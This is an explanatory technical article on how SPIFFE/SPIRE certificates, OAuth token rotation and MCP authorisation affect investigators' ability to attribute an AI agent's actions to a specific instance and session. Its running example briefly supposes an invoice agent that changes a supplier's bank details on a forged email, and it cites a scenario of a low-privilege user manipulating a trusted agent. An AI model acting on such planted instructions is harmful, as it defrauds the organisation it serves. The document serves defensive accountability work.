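# Short-lived credentials, SPIFFE identities and rotated OAuth tokens as evidence in AI agent incidents

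## How AI agents prove who they are, and what an investigator asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may read a mailbox, query a database, change a record or deploy code. To act on another system, it needs a credential, which is data that software presents to prove its identity or its right to act. Over roughly the past decade, security engineers have been replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire within minutes or hours and that other software replaces automatically. AI agents are now getting such credentials too. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but it can also complicate an investigation into harm that an agent caused, because the records tying an action to one running copy of the agent may not outlast the credential.

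### From the model to the log

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's supplier invoices. Its language model only produces text. To change a supplier's bank details, the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and an ordinary program around the model turns that output into a network request. This program usually runs in a container, an isolated package of software that shares a machine with other containers. A scheduling system such as Kubernetes starts and deletes containers as demand changes. An agent instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own container and its own conversation in memory.

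The program attaches a credential to the request. The accounting service checks the credential, changes the bank details and adds a log entry, which typically contains the time, the operation and whatever name the credential carried. The email that prompted the change, the model's output and the identity of the container all stay on the agent's side.

An agent's calls to a service look like calls from any other software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, therefore treats an agent as a client application to which existing practice applies. The paper describes one difference that matters for evidence. A conventional application acts when the user clicks a button or completes a form, which is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wanted. An agent may act on a forwarded email thread, or on a scanned invoice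 with a spoken instruction, and the model has to infer from these how much the user has authorised.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to outside data and services. Its first version had no authentication, as South recounts, and its developers later settled on OAuth, an older standard that deals mainly with what a program may do and for whom. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists MCP and OAuth among the standards for a planned demonstration project on agents. It also lists SPIFFE, a standard for naming software so that a service can tell which program is calling, and SPIRE, the program that implements it.

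### Signatures and certificates

Both standards use public-key signatures. A program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message. This check doesn't show whose key it is, so programs also use certificates. A certificate is a short document stating that a given public key belongs to a given name between two dates, and it is signed by a certificate authority that both sides trust. A service that has the authority's public key can check the certificate of a program it has never dealt with before. It can then require the program to sign some fresh data to show that it holds the private key, so a copied certificate is useless without that key. A token is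 a simpler credential, a piece of data that the program sends with its request, often signed by the issuer. Anyone with a copy of a basic "bearer" token can use it.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes, proposed SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) in 2016. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem SPIFFE addresses as a regress. A program needs a password to open a database. Somebody has to protect that password, perhaps in an encrypted store, but then the program needs another secret to open the store, and somebody has to protect that too. SPIFFE breaks the regress by basing a program's identity on what the operating system and the cloud provider can observe about it, so the program can start with no secret.

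SPIFFE gives names to workloads. A workload is a program that an operator has configured and started to do one job, and many copies of it may run on different machines. An agent's program is a workload. Its name, the SPIFFE ID, looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://acme.com/billing/payments`. The first part, `acme.com`, is the trust domain, the organisation or environment whose keys authenticate the name. A workload proves its name with a signed document, the SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which can be a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because someone who intercepts a token can replay it. The software that receives an SVID checks it against a trust bundle, the trust domain's set of public keys.

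SPIRE has two parts. The SPIRE Server holds the signing keys and a register of workloads. The SPIRE Agent, which is not an AI agent, runs on every machine that hosts a registered workload. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps for issuing certificates, and Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives a worked example for a payments program on Amazon's cloud.

1. An administrator writes a registration entry, which maps a SPIFFE ID to properties that the workload must have. In Vega's example there are four: a virtual machine in a certain security group, a certain Kubernetes namespace, a certain service account, and a container started from a certain software image.
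2. The SPIRE Agent proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it submits an identity document that Amazon issues to the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. The server then gives the SPIRE Agent an SVID of its own and the registration entries that apply to that machine.
3. The SPIRE Agent generates key pairs for those entries and sends the server requests for certificates. The server signs them, and the SPIRE Agent keeps the resulting SVIDs in a cache. The private keys never cross the network.
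4. The workload starts and calls a local interface, presenting no password. The SPIRE Agent learns the caller's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties, consulting the local Kubernetes component if there is one.
5. The SPIRE Agent compares these properties with the registration entries, finds the SPIFFE ID that matches, and hands over the SVID with its private key and the trust bundle.

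The server thus signs a certificate before the workload asks for it, and takes no part in checking the workload. The server can identify which machine obtained a certificate, but only that machine can detect which of its processes then collected it.

The server signs a new certificate at each renewal for as long as the workload runs. A certificate SVID lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and is replaced by default halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. An AI agent instance that runs for eight hours on these settings uses about sixteen certificates, all under the same name. The server also replaces its signing keys, which last 24 hours by default, so the contents of the trust bundle change too.

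Vega puts authorisation, which determines what a workload may do, outside the scope of both projects. An accounting service can use a SPIFFE ID to identify the payments program as the caller, but it needs some other basis for deciding whether that program may change bank details.

### OAuth: access tokens, refresh tokens and rotation

OAuth supplies one such basis. It lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft of the next version, defines an access token as a credential that represents specific access attributes, such as scope (the list of permitted operations) and lifetime. An authorisation server issues the token with the approval of the person who controls the account.

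Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies this to agents as follows. The agent's program sends a request to a tool server without a token. The tool server rejects the request and points the program to a description of the authorisation server it relies on. The program opens the authorisation server's page in a browser, where the user approves the requested scopes. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token, along with a secret value that shows it started the process. The program then attaches the token, which is valid only for that tool server, to every request it sends there.

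If the tool server has to call a further service, such as the accounting service, it must not pass on the token it received. It uses a separate token from that service's own authorisation server, so the service's log may contain the tool server's token but not the agent's. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how tool servers authenticate to further services, and that developers often write their own solutions.

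MCP also allows agents to work without an OAuth token, because authorisation is optional in the protocol. A tool server that communicates with a program on the same machine over standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment it runs in.

When an access token expires, a program that holds a refresh token can obtain a new access token without interrupting the user. The refresh token is a second credential, which the program sends only to the authorisation server. Agents particularly need refresh tokens because a long task can outlast the first access token, as both South and the Agentic AI Foundation point out. A refresh token is also more valuable to steal than an access token. It represents the full scope of access that the user granted to the program, according to *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), and whoever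 can use it can keep obtaining access tokens.

Rotation is a defence against that. Each time the program uses its refresh token, the authorisation server issues a new one and invalidates the old, while keeping a note of how the two are related. Suppose a thief has copied the token. Sooner or later either the thief or the legitimate program presents a token that the other has already used up, and the authorisation server learns that something is wrong. It has no way to tell which of the two sent the stale token. It revokes the current one, ending its validity early, and the legitimate program has to obtain fresh approval. (Revocation here is a response to an event, whereas expiry happens on schedule.)

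Some programs, such as an application installed on a user's laptop, cannot keep a permanent secret. For these "public" clients, Lodderstedt and colleagues require either token rotation or a cryptographic tie between token and holder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation.

### Why the lifetimes are short

Feldman and colleagues observe two problems with permanent secrets. Passwords and keys written into source code or machine images tend to turn up in public repositories. Replacing a leaked secret is also risky, because every service that uses it has to change at the same time and any service that somebody forgets may stop working. Organisations therefore put replacement off. Automatic renewal leaves no permanent secret in a file to leak, and it replaces credentials throughout the day whether or not anyone suspects a theft.

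Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft. As Vega puts it, "An attacker cannot reuse a stolen key after it expires." On SPIRE's default settings, a workload's current certificate is never more than about 30 minutes old and lasts an hour, so a thief who copies it with its private key has between 30 and 60 minutes to use it. This helps against a single theft but does much less against an intruder who stays on the machine and can collect each new credential as it arrives.

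Under OAuth, whoever runs the authorisation server sets token lifetimes, and published advice varies. Airlock's *Security best practices for OAuth 2.0 and OIDC*, a security vendor's documentation, recommends less than an hour for access tokens. Arcade, a company that makes tooling for agents, mentions 15 minutes as a possible lifetime for an agent's token.

| Credential | Typical lifetime | Documentation |
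|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE certificate | 1 hour, with replacement after 30 minutes | SPIFFE |
| SPIFFE token | 5 minutes | SPIFFE |
| SPIRE Server signing key | 24 hours | SPIFFE |
| OAuth authorisation code | A few seconds | Airlock |
| OAuth access token | Less than an hour | Airlock |
| OAuth refresh token | Depends on the use | Airlock |

### The investigator's questions

Suppose the invoice agent wrongly changed a supplier's bank details, and nobody noticed until the supplier complained about a missing payment three weeks later. The time between an action and the start of its investigation, here three weeks, is the discovery delay. With the settings above, every credential the agent used that day has long since expired, except perhaps a refresh token, and Kubernetes may have deleted the container. The investigator has to establish which agent instance took the action and on whose behalf,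 which is called attribution.

An investigator asks which instance of the agent acted. The accounting log may give a SPIFFE ID or an OAuth client name, but several instances may have been using the same one. Which one acted matters because each had its own conversation and had read different emails, so only one of them may have received a fraudulent instruction.

An investigator asks on whose behalf the agent acted. Agents' actions are now often indistinguishable from their users', which South identifies as a source of accountability gaps. For example, the log may record that an accounts clerk changed the bank details, although the agent did it while the clerk was at lunch. South proposes explicit delegation, in which the agent proves that it acts for the clerk but remains identifiable as separate from the clerk. OAuth also lets a program obtain a token for itself, and that token doesn't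 name a user.

An agent that lacks a scope can request a new token in the middle of a task. Under MCP, the program combines the scopes it asked for earlier with the ones it now needs. The agent's permissions may therefore differ between 10:05 and 10:20, so the investigator needs the scopes of the particular token behind the action. The investigator also needs to know whether the clerk's instruction covered the change, which a token's scope doesn't show.

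An investigator also asks in what order events happened. A forged email may explain why an agent changed bank details, but only if the agent read it before making the change. The events are recorded in the logs of several machines, whose clocks may not match, and under a series of different tokens. When an agent starts sub-agents and hands them parts of a task, the chain of events gets longer.

Finally, an investigator asks whether the record is true. Some of the logs come from the agent's own program, which is itself under investigation. Even an accurate log can mislead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly with US and other agencies, treats accountability as a separate category of risk. In one of its scenarios, reported by TechInformed, a person with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that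 person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, and the audit log may look legitimate.

Booth and colleagues put much the same questions to the public in February 2026: how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, how to bind those actions back to a human authorisation, and whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

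### The claim under test

Short-lived credentials could make all five questions harder to answer, and the strong version of that worry is that rotation destroys evidence. That attribution needs a link from action to instance is close to a matter of definition. Whether part of the link disappears with the credential, and whether ordinary logs preserve it, are questions of fact about particular software and its settings. SPIRE Server's audit log, for instance, is off until an administrator turns it on. There is also a difference between losing a record and never having made one. If no system ever noted which copy of the invoice agent held which credential, a permanent password would have left the investigator no better off. Set out in full, the claim has four premises:

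1. To attribute an action to an agent instance, an investigator needs a link from the action to a credential, and from that credential to the instance that used it.
2. Part of this link exists only while the credential is valid or the running copy is alive.
3. The logs that organisations ordinarily keep do not save that part.
4. Rotation and expiry can therefore destroy the link before an investigation begins.

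## What counts as one agent instance

The claim that rotation destroys evidence assumes that an investigator is looking for one definite agent instance that took an action. That instance seems easy to identify in the invoice example, which has one container, one conversation in memory and one change to a supplier's bank details. In other deployments, a container may handle many conversations at once, a conversation may continue after its container stops, or an agent may start helpers of its own. The question of which agent acted then has several correct answers, each based on a different identifier.

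### Levels of identity

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of an agent's identity. The model is the trained artifact, with its weights and architecture. The agent is a configured deployment of that model, with instructions and a set of permitted tools. The workload is the running process or container. Delegated identity is authority that comes from a person or an organisation. An investigator also needs to tell apart the conversations in one container and the sub-agents started by one agent, since there may be several of each.

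| Level | What can name it | How long the name lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's version name, or a hash of the weights | Until retraining |
| Deployed software | A hash of the container image or of the agent's instructions | Until somebody changes the code or the instructions |
| Role or service account | The account name, often used as the SPIFFE ID | As long as the operator keeps the account |
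| Container | An identifier from Kubernetes, or an instance identifier in the SPIFFE ID | The life of the container |
| Conversation or task session | A session number from the agent's own program | As long as that program keeps the session |
| Sub-agent | Often just a label inside the parent's program | One sub-task |

(A hash is a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file changes.)

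Names for the model, the software and the role are stable, but many copies share them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently. They add that a model card, the usual public description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches it. The model version may help explain why an error was likely, but it cannot identify the copy that made it. Containers, sessions and sub-agents have their own names, but these usually come from the operator's software and may not appear anywhere else. In the invoice example, the accounting service logs the role, but the investigator needs to identify the conversation.

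Otsuka and colleagues, using SPIFFE as their example, say that workload identity shows which specific execution is on the network at a given moment, even when thousands of copies run the same configuration. An operator can set SPIFFE up to do this, but the standard doesn't require it.

### What a SPIFFE ID names

SPIFFE's core specification allows the path, the part of the ID after the trust domain, to identify a workload uniquely, but leaves its meaning to the administrator. In one of the specification's examples, an administrator lets any process on a particular set of machines present the same identity. In another, the ID contains the name of a Kubernetes service account, as in `spiffe://k8s-west.example.com/ns/staging/sa/default`. Under the specification, such schemes are the administrator's conventions, and SPIFFE does not guarantee them.

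In SPIRE, many processes can share one SPIFFE ID. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a registration entry contains the ID, the properties a workload must match, and a parent ID that determines which machines the workload may run on. In the guide's example, the parent `spiffe://acme.com/web-cluster` covers every Amazon virtual machine tagged as a web server. Another entry assigns `spiffe://acme.com/webapp` to processes on those machines that run under Unix group 1000. The entry doesn't limit how many processes can match, so five hundred copies would all receive the ID, as would an unrelated program started under the same group.

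On Kubernetes, copies of an agent commonly share an ID by default. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, explains how this happens with Istio, which manages connections between services. Istio derives the SPIFFE ID from the service account of a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. If an operator asks for four copies of a trading agent, all four get the same service account and therefore the same ID. Diagrid, another vendor, presents this as an advantage because the ID stays the same when an agent restarts, moves to another host or grows to ten copies. This is useful for access control, since a rule that admits the invoice agent should not break whenever a container restarts, but an investigator may need to know about the restart.

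Copies can share a certificate as well as a name. Each SPIRE Agent holds one current certificate per registration entry, so forty copies spread over five machines under one entry would use only five certificates. Even if the accounting service had logged the certificate's serial number, that would only have narrowed the search to about eight copies.

### Finer names and their costs

An operator who wants to name each copy can put an instance identifier in the path. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) gives an example of a service whose path ends with a random identifier for one instance. The draft comes from WIMSE, the Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on workload identity. It covers SPIFFE IDs and other formats, and leaves the choice of granularity to the issuer. *Agent Identity and Access Management* also proposes instance identifiers, with paths ending in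 `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

The blog post then raises the main difficulty, which is writing access policies for names that software generates as it runs. An accounting service that used to admit one name now has to admit forty that keep changing. It could admit every name that begins with the invoice agent's path, but Rosomakho and Salowey advise against such matching unless a policy explicitly provides for it, because it can admit the wrong workload. So the operator has to define the prefix carefully and control who can register names under it. Detailed paths may also reveal to outside services how a company organises its systems.

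Another risk with a number like `001` is that a new container may take it over from a deleted one, making their log entries look alike. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that reassigning identifiers can confuse audit trails. Long random identifiers largely avoid the problem.

Alternatively, an operator can register each copy separately under the same name. SPIRE allows several registration entries to specify the same SPIFFE ID, and each entry has a unique number. If every pod has its own entry, every pod also gets its own certificate. The accounting service can still accept a single name, while SPIRE's records can distinguish the copies that share it. A controller can register each new matching pod automatically, as Istio's documentation describes. The operator defines the format of the pods' identities in a setting in SPIRE's controller.

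This works only if the accounting service logs something specific to the certificate, such as its serial number, as well as the name. SPIFFE's guide gives commands for changing an entry and for deleting it permanently, so an investigator also needs a record of the entry as it stood at the time of the action.

Registration also suits containers better than conversations. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) rejects giving each user a separate SPIFFE certificate because that would not scale. SPIRE manages certificates for long-lived workloads that register at deployment, whereas users come and go with their login sessions. The same objection applies to registering every email thread an invoice agent handles. Red Hat's design uses SPIFFE for the infrastructure and separate tokens to show whom the agent is acting for.

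A third option is to add claims, which are statements inside a token. SPIFFE's token format lets operators add any claims they like, including an instance or session number. SPIFFE urges caution, partly because issuer and recipient may understand a claim differently, and partly because a claim that was true at issue may be false when the workload uses the token. An instance number is fairly safe because it stays the same for as long as the container runs, but a session number can become outdated while the token is still valid. If a container obtains a five-minute token and switches to another conversation a minute later, it will present the wrong session number for four minutes unless it requests a new token. The operator would also be relying on tokens where SPIFFE recommends certificates.

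Teleport, an access software vendor, notes that a workload can hold several SVIDs for different purposes. An agent could in principle prove its role with one and its instance with another. This seems hard to reconcile with *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier.

Whichever method an operator chooses, a single agent will probably appear under different names in different places. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) report that their own product at Aurite AI represents an agent's identity differently in storage, the audit record and the access policy. They keep a fixed mapping between the three so that staff can trace one identity through all of them during an incident. They also report ongoing overhead, because their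 identity layer needs a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the main one, for every workload.

### Hard cases

#### Forty copies under one ID

Suppose the company runs forty copies of the invoice agent under one SPIFFE ID, and each copy handles 25 email threads a day. An investigator who has only the ID from the accounting log would have to consider all 1,000 of that day's threads. A container identifier would reduce that to 25, and a session identifier to one.

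These are forty agent instances that share one name. Rosomakho and Salowey allow copies to share an identifier when the operator intends to treat them as the same workload for authentication, authorisation and auditing. That is reasonable for an ordinary web service, because any copy would normally have handled a given request in the same way. *Agent Identity and Access Management* argues that agents are different because copies that start out identical diverge as they build up context. Its hypothetical example is a trading agent that starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. while three other copies of the same code behave differently.

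The argument is convincing for agents that keep a memory from one task to the next. If an agent starts every task with the same instructions and retains nothing afterwards, which container did the work matters much less, and something in the particular task will usually explain an odd action.

#### One container, many sessions

The 25 threads may all be open in the same container at once. Under the definition used so far, they would then belong to one agent instance, because only one copy is running. Only one thread contained the forged email, so naming the instance does not identify which thread was involved.

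Otsuka and colleagues observe that workload identity authenticates the container, not its content. SPIRE can check the service account and the software image, but it cannot determine which conversation led to a particular request. The agent's own program has to record that when it makes the request. Relying on the program's record is undesirable if the program is itself under investigation, though an operator can reduce this reliance by giving each session its own container.

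#### A session that moves

Suppose the agent reads the forged email on Monday afternoon and pauses until a manager approves the change. Kubernetes deletes the container overnight. On Tuesday a new container loads the saved conversation, receives the approval and changes the bank details.

That is one session and two agent instances. A container identifier in the accounting log would lead the investigator to Tuesday's container, which took the action. But the cause lies in what Monday's container read, and Tuesday's log may begin with the manager's approval. Connecting the two containers requires a session identifier that stays the same across the move and a record of which container held the session when. Longer-lived credentials wouldn't connect them, because both containers would have had the same role name anyway.

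#### Sub-agents inside one process

The invoice agent might start one sub-agent to read emails, another to look up suppliers and another to enter changes. If all three run inside the parent's process, they share its process number, service account and software image. SPIRE identifies callers by these properties, so it cannot tell the sub-agents apart. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the language model from accessing credentials, so that a malicious instruction cannot trick it into revealing them. The surrounding program therefore attaches the credential for every sub-agent.

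South argues that a service at the end of a chain of agents should be able to verify the whole delegation path back to the user. Giving sub-agents their own credentials could help, particularly if they run in separate containers. Inside a single process, the path exists only if the parent program records which sub-agent it started, for what purpose, and which requests came from it.

#### An agent using a person's login

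When the agent signs in as the accounts clerk, a log may still hold a network address or a burst of forty changes in a minute, which no clerk could have typed. These signs may suggest that software was at work, so Oswal and Cadeddu slightly overstate the problem when they say the agent's actions are indistinguishable from the clerk's "in every downstream log". But the signs do not identify an instance.

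Giving the agent its own user account is better because it separates the agent's actions from the clerk's, but it does not show which of forty copies acted or which employee asked it to. A commentary in SC Media describes teams that create agents as "users" in the system that handles human logins, and argues that this works only until somebody tries to audit who did what.

It seems best, then, to reserve the term "agent instance" for one running copy and to treat the session separately. To attribute the change of bank details, the investigator needs to identify the instance, the session, the sub-agent if there was one, and the person or organisation behind the task.

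### What recent proposals ask for

South wants logs to record which agent instance performed an action and who authorised it. The paper cites earlier research on identifying agents and argues that identification will involve knowing both the instance that acted and the properties of the system. It also argues that the client ID an agent receives when it registers with an MCP server is inadequate for identifying the agent or its workload. Under the open registration that MCP has used, any program could obtain such an ID without being linked to an accountable person or company.

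South describes several better identity models, which differ in how precisely they identify an instance. The paper considers the "enhanced service account" the most likely near-term choice for companies. It adds details such as the agent's model, provider and version to the agent's token, but forty copies of the same version would all carry the same details, so this approach does not by itself provide the instance-level logs the paper asks for. A "delegated user sub-identity" derives the agent's identity from a user's session. This separates the clerk's agent from the manager's, but not necessarily two tasks that the clerk started in the same session. Under "sovereign and portable" identity, each instance can have a globally unique identifier and manage its own keys.

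The paper also recommends permanently removing a retired or compromised agent's identity from every connected system, so that no forgotten permissions remain. This is good access control, but if operators also delete the only record of what the identity referred to, nobody will be able to interpret it in old logs. They can avoid this by archiving that record before deleting the live account.

*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an individual draft by two Huawei engineers, focuses on giving agents identities distinct from those of users and devices. It proposes a "dual-identity credential" containing the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. The owner signs the agent's request for a credential before the agent submits it, at a gateway on the way to the identity server, or in reply to a challenge from that server. A service could then identify both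 the agent and its owner. The draft allows the owner to be an automated policy engine as well as a person, so the signature shows that the owner's key was used to approve the credential, but not necessarily that a person considered it.

Kasselman and co-authors from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta wrote the most developed of these drafts. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, unique to that agent. However, it adopts Rosomakho and Salowey's identifier, which may refer to a single instance or to a whole group of copies. If the operator regards the forty copies as one agent, one identifier for all of them satisfies the rule.

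The draft's minimum audit record leaves the same choice open, because it has no separate field for the instance or the session. The record must contain the agent's identifier, the user or system that delegated the task (if any), the resource, the requested action, the authorisation decision, the time and a correlation identifier, a value that links log entries from one request or transaction. It must also cover any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later revocation. The correlation identifier could lead an investigator to the right session if the agent's program recorded the same value alongside the conversation. The draft says that operators should be able to reconstruct a task's complete execution chain, but an operator could log every required field and still be unable to do so.

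The WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a working-group version replaced it in September 2026. Researchers had already argued for identifying the particular agent instance. The drafts that followed allow operators to give each instance its own identifier but do not require it.

### How often organisations share credentials

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are permanent passwords for software. They describe the rest as using credentials inherited from people. They quote these figures from another publication without giving the sample size, question wording or sponsor, so the figures are at best a rough indication that shared credentials are common.

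They also do not measure how many organisations can trace what an agent did. An organisation that gives its invoice agent a service account could count as treating the agent as an independent identity, even if forty copies use that account and nobody records the sessions. An organisation with a shared key might still trace an action if the agent's own logs are good. Otsuka and colleagues cite another analysis, of 27 million non-human identities, which found 144 non-human identities for every human one, but that count includes software accounts of all kinds. A useful survey would ask organisations to name the container and session behind a real action from last month.

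If shared keys are anywhere near as common as the 45.6% figure suggests, many organisations could not attribute an action from the credential alone, even on the day it happened. Rotation cannot be the cause in those cases, because a shared API key typically stays the same for months.

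## What a SPIFFE identity proves after its certificate has expired

Suppose the company has given every copy of its invoice agent its own SPIFFE certificate instead of a shared key. The copy that changed the supplier's bank details held a certificate that expired within the hour, so the accounting service would reject it today. The certificate may still be useful as evidence, because a service and an investigator check it for different purposes.

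An expired certificate can still show an investigator whether the issuer had tied a certain name to a certain key at a particular time, such as 10:20 on a given day in March, even though a service would only check it to decide whether to let a caller in now. The issuer calculates the signature from the certificate's contents, and anyone who repeats the check years later gets the same result. The standard procedure for checking certificates takes the date as an input, so an investigator can run it for a moment in the past.

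The check requires the SVID, the issuer's public key from that time, and evidence of when the issuer signed the SVID. An investigator has these only if someone saved them, whereas a service receives the SVID from the caller, finds the key in the current trust bundle, and can use its own clock for the time.

### What the SVID contains

SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* defines the certificate form of a SPIFFE identity, which uses the same X.509 format as website certificates. Each certificate must contain exactly one SPIFFE ID, partly because several would complicate auditing. The specification sets no certificate lifetime and adds no serial number rule, but under the general X.509 rules an issuer gives each certificate a different serial number.

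SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* defines the token form, which has fewer required fields: the workload's SPIFFE ID, the audience (the service that should accept the token) and the expiry time. It does not require the time of issue. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* describes a newer token form that also contains the workload's public key. The workload has to send this token with a fresh proof that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE still classes this form as "incubating", and SPIRE's setting for it is experimental.

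| | Certificate | Token | Token with a public key (WIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1 hour by default in SPIRE | 5 minutes by default in SPIRE | Typically minutes to hours |
| Renewal in SPIRE | Halfway through its lifetime by default | When a workload asks, unless the SPIRE Agent supplies a cached token | Experimental |
| Unique identifier | Serial number | Optional | Optional |
| Identifier of the signing key | Not required by SPIFFE | Optional | Required |
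| Workload's public key | Yes | No | Yes |

A token's optional fields matter more to an investigator than to a service. If a token doesn't identify its signing key, the investigator may have to try each archived key. This should be rare, since SPIRE and other common software reject such tokens. An identifier for the token itself is more likely to be missing. HashiCorp's Vault, which also issues SPIFFE tokens, includes one only if an administrator turns on a setting. Without this identifier, two tokens for the same workload and service may differ only in their timestamps and signatures.

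A service can safely save a certificate, but saving a whole token is riskier because anyone who reads the log can use the token until it expires. A saved token is also weaker evidence. It shows that the issuer created it for the invoice agent, but not who sent it, because the agent didn't sign it. SPIFFE's example is a token that Alice may use with both Bob and Chuck. Once Chuck has received it, he can send it to Bob and pass as Alice.

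The newer form is better suited to auditing. According to SPIFFE, an investigator can match the service's log entry to the issuer's if both record the token's identifier. But an issuer may give the same token to several copies of a workload on one machine, and the specification warns implementers to consider how this affects auditing. As with the shared certificates described earlier, the identifier may then point to a group of copies rather than a single one.

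### Where the issuer's old keys go

Before a SPIRE signing key expires, by default after 24 hours, the server prepares a new key, adds its public half to the trust bundle, and then starts signing with the new key. For a while the bundle contains both keys, so services accept certificates signed with either. In the example in SPIFFE's bundle specification, a signing certificate is valid from January to April, and its replacement joins the bundle in mid-February.

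SPIFFE's federation specification, which covers trust between organisations, recommends removing an old key from the bundle once no valid SVIDs signed with it remain. Whoever publishes a bundle must serve the most recent version, and other organisations should store the latest one they fetch. The bundle has no history section. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, SPIRE's code has routines for pruning both the bundle and the journal of signing authorities. The server now keeps that journal in its database, according to Safety CLI's copy of the changelog, but the journal is a poor substitute for an archive because it can be pruned.

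The current bundle doesn't show why a key was removed. The key may have reached its scheduled end, or an operator may have revoked it after a theft, and an investigator would treat certificates signed with it very differently depending on which happened. SPIRE has separate commands for marking a key as "tainted" and for revoking it, so an operator who records their use can preserve the reason. The identity company Defakto offers a more direct record. If an administrator turns on audit logging, its server can log when an operator prepares, activates, taints or removes a set of signing keys, according to Defakto's *Audit Logging (OCSF)*.

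Some deployments keep the relevant public key for much longer. SPIRE can obtain its signing certificates from an existing company authority, whose own key may last for years. The investigator then needs SPIRE's intermediate certificate to connect the workload's certificate to that authority. This doesn't help with tokens, whose signing keys are separate entries in the bundle. Some issuers also use longer-lived signing keys. Defakto's *Server Key Rotation*, for example, gives a lifetime of 90 days. Such a key would still be within its lifetime 84 days after an action only if it was at most six days old when the action took place.

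Rotation requires an organisation to stop trusting old public keys, but it can keep copies of them. An archive of one certificate key and one token key a day would probably take up less than a few megabytes a year. It would also create little security risk as long as nobody loaded the old keys back into a live bundle. Private keys would be dangerous to keep, but an investigator doesn't need them.

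The archive has to record the trust domain's name alongside each bundle, because the bundle doesn't contain it. The archive should also record when each bundle was in use. SPIFFE recommends a sequence number that rises with every change, which puts the bundles in order. But the numbers don't have to be consecutive, so a jump from 41 to 43 doesn't prove that somebody removed bundle 42.

If another company runs the accounting service, the investigator must also establish which foreign bundles that company accepted at the time. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) reviewed SPIRE and two other approaches to identity across organisations and found that none leaves a tamper-evident record of federation membership. The investigator may therefore have a copy of the right bundle but no good evidence that the accounting service was using it.

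### What SPIRE records about issuance and registration

SPIRE's database contains the current registration entries, the machines that have proved their identity, and the keys in use, but it doesn't keep a record of every certificate the server has signed. The audit log might help if an administrator has turned it on, but SPIFFE's reference describes the setting without listing the log's fields. An operator who wants certificate serial numbers should check before an incident that the log includes them.

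Registrations can disappear even if nobody deletes them by hand. An administrator can give an entry an expiry date, after which the server prunes it. SPIFFE describes that date as a data management feature with no security purpose. The server can also purge records of machines whose own SVIDs expired longer ago than a period the operator sets. An experimental feature keeps a list of recent changes to help the server update its cache, but deletes each item from the list after 12 hours by default.

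Deleting a registration limits what an old certificate can show, although certificate rotation doesn't cause such deletions. Suppose an administrator deletes the invoice agent's registration in April. The agent's March certificate still verifies against the archived key, and its SPIFFE ID is still readable. But the investigator can no longer look up which service account and software image a program needed in March to receive that ID. If someone later registers the same name for different software, the current entry will be misleading.

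The machine that ran the workload may have no record of why a particular process received the invoice agent's name. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.3*, the SPIRE Agent stopped logging selectors, the properties it checks, in version 1.14.3 because they might reveal sensitive information. This precaution is reasonable, but it removes evidence an investigator might have used.

Defakto's optional log gives more detail about issuance. It records every attempt to issue an SVID, including failures, with the SPIFFE ID, the time, the requesting machine and, for successful attempts, the set of signing keys. An investigator could use that set to identify the right archived key. However, Defakto's published examples contain no certificate serial number, and the server only writes the events to its output, so the operator has to collect and store them.

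### What mutual TLS leaves for a third party

Workloads usually present their certificates through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides show a certificate. During the opening exchange, or handshake, the client and server contribute fresh random values and derive shared secret keys. The client sends its certificate and signs a summary of the handshake with its private key, and the server checks the signature. After that, both sides use the shared keys to encrypt their messages and detect any alteration.

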